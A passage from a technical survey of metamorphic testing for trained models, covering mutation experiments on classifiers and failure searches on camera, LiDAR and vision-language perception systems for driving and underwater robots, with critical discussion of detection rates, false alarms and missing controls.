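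The first relation is that reordering the pixels, in the same way in every training and test image, leaves every score unchanged. Take images with three pixels, a = (a₁, a₂, a₃) and b = (b₁, b₂, b₃), and reorder them as a′ = (a₂, a₃, a₁) and b′ = (b₂, b₃, b₁). For the linear kernel,

K(a′, b′) = a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + a₁b₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ = K(a, b).

For the RBF kernel,

K(a′, b′) = exp(−γ[(a₂ − b₂)² + (a₃ − b₃)² + (a₁ − b₁)²]) = K(a, b),

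because the exponent contains the same three squares in another order. Every value of K stays the same, so training solves the same problem and each test image gets the same score. The argument works for 64 pixels as well as for three.

The other three relations have equally short proofs:

- Changing the order of the training images changes nothing, because the minimisation uses the same terms and constraints in any order.
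- With the RBF kernel, adding a constant k to every pixel in all images changes nothing, because (a₁ + k) − (b₁ + k) = a₁ − b₁.
- With the linear kernel, doubling and tripling a test image moves its score in equal steps. If S is the sum in D(x), then D(x) = S + b, D(2x) = 2S + b and D(3x) = 3S + b, so D(3x) − D(2x) = D(2x) − D(x) = S.

The mutation tool produced 52 mutants with the linear kernel and 50 with the RBF kernel. Dwarakanath and colleagues discarded those that crashed or did not affect the output, which left the same six for both kernels. All six read the label from the wrong column of the data file, so the program used a pixel's brightness as the label instead of the digit. Reordering the pixels puts a different pixel in that column, which changes the scores. Only this relation detected all six mutants under both kernels. Adding a constant detected all six under the RBF kernel,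 and the remaining two relations detected none.

The perfect score therefore covers only one kind of mistake, in the few lines that load the data. The experiment planted no faults in the library code that solves the minimisation problem, which is what the proofs are about.

The second program is TensorFlow's official version of ResNet-32, a deep network that sorts colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes. Two of its metamorphic relations are exact and apply to the trained network. Before classifying an image, the program subtracts the mean of its pixel values, μ, and divides by their standard deviation, σ. An image that the tester has already normalised this way has μ = 0 and σ = 1, so normalising it again leaves it unchanged. Multiplying every pixel by a positive constant k doesn't change the normalised image either, since (kx − kμ)/(kσ) = (x − μ)/σ.

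The other two relations require retraining. One reorders the red, green and blue channels in all the training and test images. The other rotates or transposes all the images in one of seven ways that keep neighbouring pixels together. The results should be nearly the same, but this is not mathematically guaranteed. The first layer computes sums such as r·w₁ + g·w₂ + b·w₃ from the three colour values of a pixel. If the channels are reordered, a network with its weights reordered in the same way computes the same sums. An equally good network therefore exists, but training starts from random weights and may end at a different one.

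Dwarakanath and colleagues therefore measured how much correct programs vary. They recorded the largest standard deviation of the test loss across the variants at any point in training. The test loss grows as predictions move away from the correct labels. For correct programs, this standard deviation never exceeded 4.8 in seven combinations of network and data set. They counted a mutant as detected when the value exceeded 9, and any threshold from 5 to 9 gave the same count. A threshold of 10 would have missed two of the detected mutants. Since the loss depends on correct labels, these two relations, as the experiment used them, still required a labelled test set.

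Retraining made the experiment slow. The researchers had to fix the random seeds and train on CPUs, because GPU runs varied even with fixed seeds. Even with only a tenth of the images, each training run took about 10 hours, and all 392 runs took a total of 163 days of computing.

Of 459 mutants, 16 remained after those that crashed, did not change the output or only changed settings such as the learning rate were discarded. Four changed the loss function, three cut the number of training files, three changed how the learning rate falls during training, two swapped training and testing, two changed the network's architecture and two padded the wrong channels. The rotation relation detected six mutants, the colour relation four, scaling two and normalising one, and together they detected eight different mutants. One of the eight subtracts a penalty on large weights where the program should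 add it, which pushes the network to overfit its training images.

The relations detected none of the four mutants that altered the network's structure. One of these mutants padded an image's channels, which gave the network more parameters than intended. The argument for the colour relation does not depend on the number of parameters, so a network of the wrong size still satisfies it. Four other mutants also went undetected.

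The paper's overall detection rate of 71% (20 out of 28) combines 12 out of 12 for the support vector machine with 8 out of 16 for ResNet. Counting each support vector machine mutant only once would make it 14 out of 22, or 64%. The relevant result for deep networks is the 50% for ResNet.

### Testing when training is random

Fixing random seeds is often impractical, so researchers developed statistical metamorphic testing, which allows for random variation in the results. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a literature review, describes it as a technique for programs that lack an oracle and give different results from run to run. The tester runs the program many times on the source input and many times on the follow-up input, then uses a hypothesis test to check whether the two sets of results differ by more than chance would explain. Early uses included a program for the inverse of the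 normal distribution function, a health-care simulation and a stochastic optimisation program.

Rehman and Izurieta (2025), in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, applied this to two networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The procedure for one relation is as follows:

1. Train the network 30 times on the original X-rays, with new random starting weights each time.
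2. Apply the relation's change to the training, validation and test images, and train the network another 30 times on the result.
3. Give each test image to the first 30 networks, and its changed version to the other 30.
4. Compare the two sets of 30 answers for that image. If they differ significantly, the relation is violated.

The researchers compared the answers in several ways. The simplest is a majority vote, which counts a change in the most common diagnosis as a violation. Suppose 25 of the first 30 networks answer "pneumonia" and 5 answer "normal", while the other 30 split 17 to 13. The majority is the same, so this method detects no violation. A chi-square test compares the full counts. If the two sets of networks behaved alike, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. This is below the usual limit of 5%, so the relation counts as violated. If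 the second set instead split 23 to 7, one of the paper's examples, the figure would be about 52%, which is not a violation. Where counts were too small for the chi-square test, the researchers used Fisher's exact test.

The researchers also compared the probabilities that the networks output. In another of the paper's examples, six networks output probabilities of 0.71 to 0.79 for a class, and six others output 0.51 to 0.57 after the change. All twelve still predict that class, but with less confidence after the change. A permutation test considers all 924 ways to split the twelve numbers into two groups of six. Only the real split and its reverse separate the groups this strongly, so the probability of such a separation arising by chance is 2/924, or about 0.2%. The researchers also used a t-test and found no major difference between the two tests.

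Rehman and Izurieta's seven metamorphic relations slightly blur the X-rays, flip them, mirror them, rotate them by 180 degrees, sharpen them, scatter 300 to 1,000 single-pixel dots over them, or add a small rectangle near the border. The training set had 5,216 images and the test set 624. Of 103 mutants, 14 were usable, seven for each network. The mutation tool could not alter the Keras and TensorFlow libraries, so Rehman and Izurieta inserted some faults there by hand.

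The seven relations together detected 12 of the 14 mutants, whichever method the researchers used to compare the answers. The choice of method mattered more for individual relations. With the majority vote, the rotation relation detected no faults in one network and five of seven in the other. With the t-test, the rectangle relation detected six of seven in each.

The same mutant survived in each network. Every network trained with this fault gave all test images the same class and probabilities, so changing the images could not change the output, as with the sine program that returns 0.5 for every angle. A labelled test set would have exposed the fault quickly. Since 390 of the 624 test images show pneumonia, a network that always answers "pneumonia" is right only 62.5% of the time.

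Rehman and Izurieta do not report how often their tests found a violation in the unmutated programs, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 12 detections came from the planted faults. They did check that the changes to the images did not significantly affect the accuracy and F1 score (another summary of classification quality) of the original networks. At the 5% limit, comparing two equivalent sets of networks produces a false violation about one time in twenty, so one comparison for each of 624 images would be expected to produce about 31 by chance. Blurring can also shift a correct network's probabilities slightly, and 30 runs on each side can be enough to make a small shift significant. The tests did not flag everything, since some relations found no violation in some mutants.

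Avoiding fixed seeds requires many more training runs. If all seven relations share the 30 runs on original images, each mutant needs 240 runs, and 14 mutants need 3,360. This was feasible for networks that trained for ten passes over about 5,000 images, but it would take a great deal of computation for a large driving model.

### Comparing the rates

Placed next to each other, the results seem to invite a ranking.

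| Program | Mutants kept | Mutants detected | What counted as detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel edge detector | 162 | 112 to 126 by each relation alone | Outputs break the relation |
| Dilation and erosion | 130 | 45 to 70 by each relation alone | Outputs break the relation |
| Support vector machine | 6, under two kernels | 6 under each kernel, all relations together | Class changes or scores differ by more than 0.000001 |
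| ResNet-32 | 16 | 8, all relations together | Loss varies by more than 9, or results of the finished network differ by 0.1 or more |
| Two pneumonia networks | 14 | 12, all relations together | Difference significant at the 5% level |

These detection rates can't be ranked against each other, because the image-processing rates are for single relations and the others are for sets. Even the two studies of deep networks are too small to show which rate is higher. If the 16 ResNet mutants were a random sample of possible coding errors, 8 detections would be compatible with a true rate of about 25% to 75%. For 12 out of 14, the range is about 57% to 98%.

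The rule for discarding mutants also affects the result. An error planted in a neural network may not change its behavior, because training can compensate. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) therefore keeps a mutant only if it passes a statistical test. The test compares the clean and faulty versions over five training runs each, with matching seeds. Five differences can have 32 combinations of signs, so at the 5% level a mutant passes only if all five go in the expected direction. The four structural mutants of ResNet produced no noticeable change in the outputs, and a rule like this might have excluded them. The ResNet rate would then have been 8 out of 12, or 67%, with the same relations.

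A fairer comparison would apply the same kinds of relation and the same rules to deep learning and conventional software. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) does this for 12 small programs, from a matrix decomposition to a neural-network classifier. It uses 292 mutants and five families of relations, and repeats each evaluation 20 times. These programs are much smaller than a working perception system.

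Planted coding errors resemble the bugs that testers want to find in a conventional program, but they represent only one source of failure in a neural network. Better statistics would not remove this obstacle. A network can also fail because of gaps in its training data, like the absence of wheelchair users in the earlier example, and retraining does not expose them. If the original X-rays included no small children, the changed ones would not either, so both groups of 30 networks would share the weakness and agree with each other. The 86% detection rate applies only to coding errors, not to such gaps.

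### How realistic planted faults in networks are

Experimenters can also plant flaws in the data. Before training, the tool DeepCrime can delete part of the training data, attach wrong labels, add noise or remove examples from classes that are already rare. It then retrains the network. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), DeepCrime's 24 operators come from 793 real faults, but the tool makes only one change at a time, while real faults in the benchmarks can combine several. A faster approach, used by the tool DeepMutation++, is to change the trained network directly, for example by shuffling some of its weights or silencing a few neurons. On a small digit-recognition network, mutation analysis took under 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime.

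Ahmed and colleagues compared both kinds of mutant with 86 real faults for which a corrected version exists. Few real faults are suitable for such work. One earlier study could reproduce only about 3% of the deep-learning faults it examined on GitHub and Stack Overflow. For each fault, the researchers made mutants from the corrected program and trained the original, mutant and faulty versions five times. For every test input t they recorded how often the corrected version was right and the mutant wrong, a share M(t), and the same share F(t) for the real fault. They then computed two measures:

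- coupling strength = Σ min(M(t), F(t)) / Σ M(t)
- behavioural similarity = Σ min(M(t), F(t)) / Σ max(M(t), F(t))

Suppose there are three test images, with M = (1, 0.4, 0) for the mutant and F = (1, 0, 0.6) for the real fault. The shared part is 1. Coupling strength is 1/1.4, or 0.71, so most of what exposes the mutant also exposes the real fault. Behavioural similarity is lower, at 1/(1 + 0.4 + 0.6), or 0.5, because it also counts the errors that only the real fault causes.

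Mutants made before training were more realistic than the edited networks. They had the highest median similarity for 64 of the 86 faults, and the difference was statistically significant. Similarity was still low, typically about 0.15 to 0.25 for DeepCrime's operators and below 0.20 for DeepMutation++. Coupling was better, at about 0.6 for the best operators, so a test that catches a mutant has a fair chance of catching the real fault too. Both measures were lower for the 19 faults in training data than for faults in training programs. The training-data faults are the closest to the missing X-rays of children, so planted faults are least convincing for training data, where trained models differ most from conventional code.

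In the most recent experiments, carefully designed planted faults resembled real ones hardly more than random changes to the weights did. In *TensorMutation*, Ahmed and colleagues trained a separate network to predict how a DeepCrime fault would change a model's weights, which avoids retraining the model. They compared the resulting mutants with 12 real faults in small classifiers. Median similarity was 0.181 for the new method, 0.130 for DeepCrime and 0.058 for DeepMutation++. A control that changed the weights by the same amount as the new method, but in random directions, reached 0.117. The new method's advantage over DeepMutation++ was statistically significant, but its advantages over DeepCrime and the control were not. Twelve faults is a small sample, and two of them had such poor test sets that every method scored zero.

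The mutants also tended to be milder than the real faults, causing errors on fewer inputs. The rates for ResNet and the pneumonia networks could be too low if milder faults are harder to detect, but too high if relations respond more to the kind of error than to its size. Both studies of realism judged errors from labels, not metamorphic relations. Running a set of relations on the 86 pairs of faulty and corrected programs would show directly whether the rates are too low or too high, and how often the relations raise false alarms on the corrected programs.

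## Failure searches on trained camera and LiDAR models

Researchers can test a trained model without planting faults in it, which avoids the question of how realistic planted faults are. They transform real camera images or LiDAR sweeps, run the model on the original and transformed inputs, and count the violations of the metamorphic relation. They then manually inspect a sample of the violations for false alarms.

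Any real failure found in a search of a trained model is the model's own, and nobody has to label the transformed inputs. But without planted faults, the total number of faults is unknown, so researchers cannot calculate a detection rate. They usually report a violation rate, which is the number of violations divided by the number of follow-up test cases. Researchers choose those test cases, often to provoke failures, so a violation rate of 14% does not mean that the model will fail on 14% of the scenes it encounters in service.

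### Objects pasted into photographs

An early example is MetaOD, a tool for testing object detectors that Wang and Su presented in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019). It pastes an extra object into a photograph and requires the detector to report everything else as before. If a detector finds two elephants, it should still find both after the tester pastes a bird into the sky. Let d(i) be the list of detections for photograph i, each with a box, a label and a confidence score, and let i′ be the same photograph with the extra object o. The relation is

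d(i′), without the detection of o, = d(i).

The pasted object never overlaps an existing one, so it hides nothing that the detector had found.

Wang and Su chose not to have MetaOD check whether the detector finds the bird, because a detector might miss a pasted object that blends badly with its surroundings. Later tools are stricter. *MultiTest* (2024), which covers systems that combine camera and LiDAR data, also requires the detector to find the inserted object, whose correct box is known because the tester put it there. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* adds the reverse relation, in which deleting an object should remove its detection and no other.

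MetaOD allows for slight drift in the boxes by comparing their intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not touch score 0. A new box matches an old one if their labels agree and their IoU is above a limit such as 0.5. MetaOD then treats the old detections as the correct answers, computes the average precision of the new ones for each object category, and records a violation if the mean is below 100%. Because the old detections can be wrong, the relation can fail even when the output has improved.

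Wang and Su cut 5,843 objects out of 1,000 photographs from COCO, a public image collection, and discarded the smallest 90%. For each new photograph, MetaOD selects an object that belongs to a category already in the photograph and resembles the objects there, then scales it to their average size.

The position of the pasted object affects the violation rate. In a pilot with 50 photographs, pasting a bird at random positions produced 1,454 violations in 14,850 images (9.8%), while pasting it close to an existing object produced 2,529 (17.0%). The detectors and photographs were the same, so the higher rate comes from the choice of position. MetaOD therefore starts close to an existing object. When it finds a violation, it moves the pasted object towards the centre of the group and keeps the new images that still cause a violation.

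The main experiment covered four commercial services and four models from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Amazon's service violated the relation on 6,060 of 38,939 images (15.6%), Google's on 2,738 of 18,655 (14.7%), Microsoft's on 2,494 of 20,453 (12.2%) and IBM's on 1,515 of 13,280 (11.4%). Together, the eight detectors produced 38,345 violations in 292,206 images (13.1%). About a quarter of these violations (9,386) came from moving an object that had already caused one, so they are not separate discoveries. The services have changed since 2019, so the figures are weak evidence about today's products.

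Wang and Su checked about 800 of the violations by sending the images to the services again and inspecting the results. All were missed objects or detections where there was nothing, not wrong labels or badly placed boxes. They do not report what share were false alarms. As evidence that the images looked natural, they compared the pattern of edges in each image before and after the insertion and found a 98% to 99% match. Since the insertion changes only a small part of the image, a crudely pasted object would probably score nearly as well.

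Retraining gives better evidence that the violations were real weaknesses. Wang and Su continued training a detector on 900 traffic photographs plus 900 images that had caused violations. Its mean average precision on 100 separate photographs was 10.5, compared with 9.3 without the extra images and 8.6 when the extra images were 900 MetaOD images not selected for violations. The test set is small, but the comparison is useful because both groups of extra images contained pasted objects.

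### Traffic rules as metamorphic relations

Some changes to a road scene, such as a pasted bird, should not affect how a car drives, but others should. *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) presents RMT, a tool that lets testers write these expectations as if-then rules in ordinary language. For example, if a pedestrian appears on the roadside, the car should slow down by at least 30%.

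RMT splits the rule at "then". In the first half, it matches the noun to a list of things found in traffic, so that "person" counts as a pedestrian, and the verb to one of three operations: add, remove or replace. It turns the second half into the inequality (x₁ − x₂)/x₁ ≥ 0.3, where x₁ is the model's speed for the original image and x₂ is its speed for the edited one. A model that drives at 50 km/h without a pedestrian and 40 km/h with one violates the rule because it slows by only 20%. RMT edits images by pasting objects at the edge of the road, or by using generative networks to remove lane lines or turn day into night.

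Deng and colleagues tested three neural networks that take a single camera image and output a speed or a steering angle. They made 3,846 follow-up test cases from 942 road images and seven rules. The Epoch, VGG16 and ResNet101 networks violated the rules 2,184, 1,314 and 941 times, respectively.

| Change and expected response | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at the roadside: slow down | 55% | 9% | 13% |
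| Speed-limit sign: slow down | 57% | 9% | 15% |
| Pedestrian at the roadside: slow down by at least 30% | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| Pedestrian, then a closer one: slow down, then slow down more | 71% | 34% | 22% |
| Lane lines removed: same steering angle | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Buildings replaced with trees: same steering angle | 1% | 42% | 0% |
| Day changed to night: slow down | 93% | 29% | 24% |

The first and third rows use the same images, and only the required slowdown differs. VGG16 nearly always slowed for a pedestrian, but hardly ever by 30%. The researchers chose the 30% themselves and no traffic code requires it, yet this one rule accounts for about a third of all the violations in the experiment. The 55% for Epoch in the first row, however, may be worse than it looks, because a network that ignored the pedestrian, and whose speed drifted slightly up or down after any edit, would break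 the rule about half the time.

Networks with similar errors on labelled data also differed in how often they broke the rules. The average error in predicted speed was 3.09 for Epoch, 3.30 for VGG16 and 3.02 for ResNet101, but Epoch broke the night rule more than three times as often as the others.

To find out whether the violations were real errors, Deng and colleagues showed 345 image pairs to drivers recruited online. The drivers rated VGG16's prediction for each edited image from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable), without knowing whether it broke a rule. Predictions that satisfied their rule had a median rating of 6 for most rules. Predictions that broke their rule also had a median of 6, except for the rules about trees and night, where the averages were 4 and 5. So for most rules, drivers found the flagged predictions as reasonable as the others.

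Deng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drivers regarded violations as likely errors. They note that the sample contained few violations for most rules, only about 5% of the pairs for pedestrians. This scarcity is a reason to distrust the ratings, but it does not make them favourable. The study does not report what share of violations people judged valid.

### Language models as authors of the rules

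*AutoMT* uses language models to write the rules that a person has to write in RMT. The researchers selected 38 traffic rules from Germany and 72 from California, and three models (ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B) turned each one into candidate relations. A relation states a type of road, a change to the scene and how the car should respond. For example, if the car is approaching an intersection and AutoMT adds a red light, the car should slow down. ChatGPT-4o then answered three questions about each candidate, such as whether the traffic rule supports it, and AutoMT kept the candidate with the best answers.

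Three experts in metamorphic testing rated the relations, and over 93% of their ratings agreed that the relation matched its traffic rule. The exceptions were mostly for relations that lacked a necessary condition. One required the car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, which is wrong if the car is already driving more slowly. AutoMT tries to avoid such cases in the next step, where a vision-language model describes the scene and a search picks a relation that fits the description and the car's current speed.

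Editing the images was harder than writing the relations. Automatic checks accepted only 41% of the follow-up test cases for Germany and 48% for California, mainly because the intended change did not appear in the edited image. Nine handwritten relations did no better overall, with 50% accepted for Germany and 39% for California, because they relied on the same editing software.

The researchers ran six driving models on the resulting scenes. AutoMT's violation rates ranged from 9% to 28%, compared with 5% to 16% for the nine handwritten relations, and were higher for every model and region. The researchers attribute this to variety, since AutoMT made 46 different kinds of change to the scenes. More false alarms could also raise the rate, and the comparison can't show which explanation is right because the researchers showed people only AutoMT's test cases.

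Fifteen licensed drivers judged 118 of AutoMT's pairs, and the researchers compared their opinions with the relations.

| | Drivers found the response unreasonable | Drivers found it reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Relation violated | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Relation satisfied | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The relations flagged 44.1% of the cases as violations, and drivers judged about two thirds of these valid (29.3% of all cases). One false alarm was a car that kept its speed when snow appeared, which drivers considered safe enough. Drivers also objected to a third of the cases that satisfied the relation, including one in which a car slowed for a red light but did not stop. Overall, the drivers and the relations agreed on 66.2% of the cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

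The drivers agreed only weakly with one another (a kappa of 0.25), so their opinions are an unreliable standard. Still, the share is similar to one found for language models. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, the researchers checked 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real failures. Faulty changes to the input were the most common cause of false alarms. If these shares are typical, testers can expect about one violation in three to be spurious and will have to identify which ones.

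### Box overlap and the lane ahead

A real violation can be unimportant, and one remedy is to ignore small changes. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) sorts changes in a detection's position and confidence into minor, small, moderate and large, and counts only moderate and large changes as violations. It leaves the thresholds to experts in the application. For a vehicle, however, the same change can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another.

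Speth, Trien and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Oracles for Metamorphic Testing*, therefore judge each change by its position relative to the vehicle. They interviewed industry experts about known defects and used the answers to derive seven transformations of LiDAR data, so that engineers can trace every test back to a reported problem. They applied these to two datasets and tested five deep-learning detectors on about half a million cases. They judged the results both by the usual IoU comparison of boxes and with new oracles that check whether a road user's box has moved into or out of the vehicle's expected lane.

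An example with invented measurements shows how the two can disagree. Suppose the vehicle's lane is 3.5 m wide, so its edges are 1.75 m from the centre line. The detector reports a car whose box, seen from above, is 4 m long and 2 m wide. After the tester transforms the sweep, the box appears 0.5 m further left. The old and new boxes share 4 × 1.5 = 6 m² and together cover 8 + 8 − 6 = 10 m², so the IoU is 0.6. This is below 0.7, a common limit for cars, so it counts as a violation wherever the car is.

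Suppose the lane test records a violation when part of the old box lies in the lane and the new box lies entirely outside it. If the car is parked on the left with its right side 4 m from the centre line, the shift moves that side to 4.5 m. The box is outside the lane both times, so there is no violation. If the car is instead cutting in from the left with its right side 1.5 m from the centre line, it sticks 25 cm into the lane. The shift moves that side to 2 m, so the output shows a clear lane and the test records a violation.

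The lane test can also catch errors that the overlap test misses. If the box of the car that is cutting in moves by only 0.3 m, the IoU is 1.7/2.3, or 0.74, which is within the limit, but the box's right side is now 1.8 m from the centre line, just outside the lane. Conversely, if a car straight ahead appears 2 m further away, the IoU drops to 4/12, or 0.33, but the box stays in the lane. A tester using only the lane rule would miss this error, which matters when the vehicle is following closely.

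Speth and colleagues counted about 48,000 failures with the IoU comparison. With the oracle for boxes that shift out of the lane, they counted 342, or roughly one for every 140 found by the IoU comparison. The choice of oracle changed the result far more than most differences between detectors would. The second oracle also made inspection possible, since at five minutes per case an engineer would need 4,000 hours for 48,000 cases but less than 29 for 342.

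Many of the cases excluded in the drop from 48,000 to 342 could be real errors about objects that happened to be in a harmless place. A detector that misplaces a parked car by half a metre may well do the same to one that is cutting in. The rate of 342 in half a million (0.07%) is not an estimate of how often these detectors would fail on the road, because the test cases are transformed recordings and not a sample of normal traffic. The lane oracle is best used to decide what to inspect first.

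### Errors within the sensor's specification

A tester who adds heavy rain to a LiDAR sweep has to argue that the simulated rain is realistic. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, avoided much of this difficulty by adding only errors that a working sensor makes anyway. Their data came from a Velodyne HDL-64E, whose distance accuracy is 5 cm according to its manual and 2 cm according to the publishers of the recordings. Pham and colleagues used the smaller figure. The recorded points already contain some error, but adding 2 cm to an existing error of 2 cm keeps the total within the manual's 5 cm.

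The recordings are 3,769 sweeps from KITTI, a public driving dataset, with 100,000 to 120,000 points each. Pham and colleagues made 15 perturbed versions of each sweep and ran five neural detectors on them, including the one in version 5.5 of Baidu's Apollo driving software. The comparison works like a metamorphic relation, since a tiny error in the points should leave the list of obstacles nearly unchanged. However, it depends on labels, because the researchers counted how many of KITTI's labelled obstacles each detector found before and after the change. A drop in the count therefore means that the detector lost real obstacles rather than phantoms.

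| Detector | Points across the sweep moved by up to 2 cm | 60% of the points on each obstacle removed | At most two points removed from the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillar | 1,278 (9.6%) | 2,768 (20.8%) | 0 |
| PointRCNN | 2,285 (17.5%) | 3,072 (23.5%) | 17 (0.1%) |
| Voxel RCNN | 587 (4.9%) | 1,786 (15.0%) | 0 |
| TED | 0 | 1,275 (9.8%) | 0 |
| Apollo 5.5 | 638 (6.5%) | 1,967 (20.1%) | 245 (2.5%) |

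The table gives the drop in the number of obstacles each detector found. For the first column, Pham and colleagues moved points by amounts drawn uniformly from the 2 cm range. For the second, they simulated an obstacle's colour changing from white to black, which makes it reflect fewer laser pulses. They could not find general measurements of this effect and took the 60% from one earlier study, so this column is less certain. TED, the newest detector, lost the fewest obstacles, perhaps partly because TED and Voxel RCNN detect only cars, which are large and reflect many points.

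The third column shows the most surprising results. Pham and colleagues deleted points on obstacles at a rate of one in 10,000, the rate of false points the sensor's manual allows for. This removed at most two points from a whole sweep. Three of the detectors were unaffected, but Apollo's found 245 fewer obstacles. The researchers explain that Apollo adds up a confidence score over all the points in a region and discards the region if the total is too low. One missing point can push a borderline obstacle below the limit.

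Part of the 245 may come from variation between runs, because some detectors give slightly different results when they process the same sweep twice. For PointRCNN the count varied by four to seven obstacles between identical runs, so its drop of 17 is not far above that. Pham and colleagues also ran Apollo five times on each input and report the median, but they do not say how much its results varied. With two points removed, Apollo's boxes for 1,510 obstacles moved by more than 10 cm, about as many as the 1,567 to 1,621 that moved with 2 cm errors on the obstacles' points. Many of these boxes might have moved without any change to the sweep. Comparing two unperturbed runs of Apollo would show how much of the effect comes from the two points.

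Pham and colleagues also added errors of the sizes they had measured to the input of software that predicts where other road users will go. For Trajectron++, a research model, the average error in the predicted path stayed close to the added error and below 16 cm. The average error rose to between 1 and 2 m when they repeated an obstacle's previous position for a single frame. Apollo's predictions changed more than Trajectron++'s, mostly along the direction of travel. These changes did not always lead to harmful driving, because Apollo revises its predictions and plans many times a second.

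### Searching for small changes with large effects

Random changes may miss a model's weak points, so some researchers use an algorithm to search for them. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, published by Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues in September 2026, applies this idea to robots that collect rubbish from the sea. Vision-language models learn from images together with text and can describe a scene in response to a written prompt, which makes them attractive underwater, where labelled images are scarce. A robot that mistakes a plant for rubbish could damage vegetation.

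The researchers tested two open models, BLIP and CLIP, on 30 underwater photographs that BLIP had classified correctly. Their tool, MetaVLM, can rotate a photograph by up to 5°, zoom in or out by up to 30%, adjust the contrast, reduce the resolution slightly, slant the image or shift it sideways by up to 3%, and it can combine these changes. Under the metamorphic relation, the model's answer should stay the same. BLIP violates the relation if its count for any of four classes (animals, vegetation, objects and trash) changes. CLIP gives a confidence for each class, and violates the relation if any confidence changes by at least 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, depending on the threshold the tester chooses.

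MetaVLM searches for combinations of transformations that change the photograph as little as possible and the answer as much as possible. It measures the change to the photograph by dividing each transformation's setting by its maximum and adding the results. For example, rotating by 2° out of a maximum of 5° and zooming by 6% out of 30% gives 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. An evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II keeps the combinations that no other combination beats on both goals, varies them and repeats the process.

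The baseline was a random search, which picks combinations without learning from earlier results. Yousaf and colleagues ran each search ten times per photograph and scored how well it balanced the two goals. For CLIP, MetaVLM was significantly better on 16 of the 30 photographs and worse on one, with no significant difference on the other 13. For BLIP, it was better on 11 and worse on seven, with no significant difference on the other 12. The guided search is clearly worthwhile for CLIP but has only a modest advantage for BLIP, perhaps because BLIP's failures are easier to find at random.

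The advantage is easier to see when few transformations are combined. The table shows how many of the combinations that each search tried caused a violation.

| Model and size of change that counts | One transformation: MetaVLM | One transformation: random | Three transformations: MetaVLM | Three transformations: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, any change in a count | 92.8% | 37.8% | 77.8% | 51.4% |
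| CLIP, at least 1 point | 73.3% | 42.9% | 99.1% | 75.2% |
| CLIP, at least 3 points | 5.5% | 1.8% | 68.1% | 9.4% |
| CLIP, at least 5 points | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 0.3% |

The rates under MetaVLM are high because the algorithm discards combinations that have little effect on the answer. The 92.8% for BLIP therefore measures how well the search works, not the chance that a small camera movement will confuse the robot. The random search does not estimate that chance either, because it chooses evenly among six transformations and real camera movements are not spread evenly across them.

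Some of the violations are probably harmless. A one-point change in CLIP's confidence need not change its answer, and with a five-point threshold, no transformation caused a violation on its own. Zooming alone accounted for 38% of the violations that MetaVLM found in BLIP. If the zoomed photograph keeps its original dimensions, zooming in by 30% leaves only 59% of the scene in view, so a fish near the edge may be cropped out, which would change the correct count. Yousaf and colleagues don't report having people inspect the violations, so it is unclear how many are harmless.

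### Missing controls and unknown causes

None of the six experiments (MetaOD, RMT, AutoMT and the studies by Speth, Pham and Yousaf and their colleagues) included a conventional detector as a control, so it is hard to tell which failures are specific to trained models. When 60% of an obstacle's points are removed, the rule-based detector described earlier would also lose the obstacle if fewer than five points remained. If a conventional detector lost a fifth of the obstacles in KITTI, much of the 20% loss in Apollo would come from missing information that no detector could recover.

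Errors of 2 cm would probably give a different result. They affect the rule-based detector only when two points are almost exactly 0.5 m apart, so it should lose few obstacles, and a loss of 17.5% like PointRCNN's would point to a cause in the trained model. The same applies to the failures MetaOD finds by pasting birds into images, because a conventional program that examines each part of an image separately would give the same answer for an elephant with or without a bird elsewhere in the picture.

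Even with a control, a violation would not show what in the trained model caused the failure. Pham and colleagues retrained four of their detectors on a mixture of one-third original and two-thirds perturbed sweeps. After retraining, three of the detectors lost between 0.8% and 10.6% fewer obstacles to perturbations; the fourth, TED, had lost none even before retraining. This suggests that the training data was part of the problem, but the small improvement for PointRCNN (0.8%) leaves room for other causes, such as network design. A conventional detector would be easy to add to this experiment, because the KITTI sweeps are public and programs such as Autoware's clustering could process both the original and perturbed sweeps.

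## Tests of complete driving, flight and robot systems

The models in the previous section ran on their own. In a working vehicle, other programs select the data the detector receives and decide what to do with its output. These programs can fail too, but they can also make a detector's error harmless. Testers can therefore check a metamorphic relation across several connected programs or on the movements of a whole vehicle. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) also distinguishes tests of single modules, such as perception, from tests of complete driving systems.

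### Stray points beside the road

Zhou and Sun (2019) tested a chain of programs in Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Apollo turns a LiDAR sweep into a list of obstacles in five steps, and they tested the first three:

1. A filter uses a detailed map to decide which points lie in the drivable area, meaning road surfaces and junctions.
2. A neural network predicts which parts of the scene belong to obstacles, and a conventional program groups these parts into objects.
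3. A box builder draws a box around each object.

They left out the last two steps, which follow objects from sweep to sweep and smooth out changes in their type.

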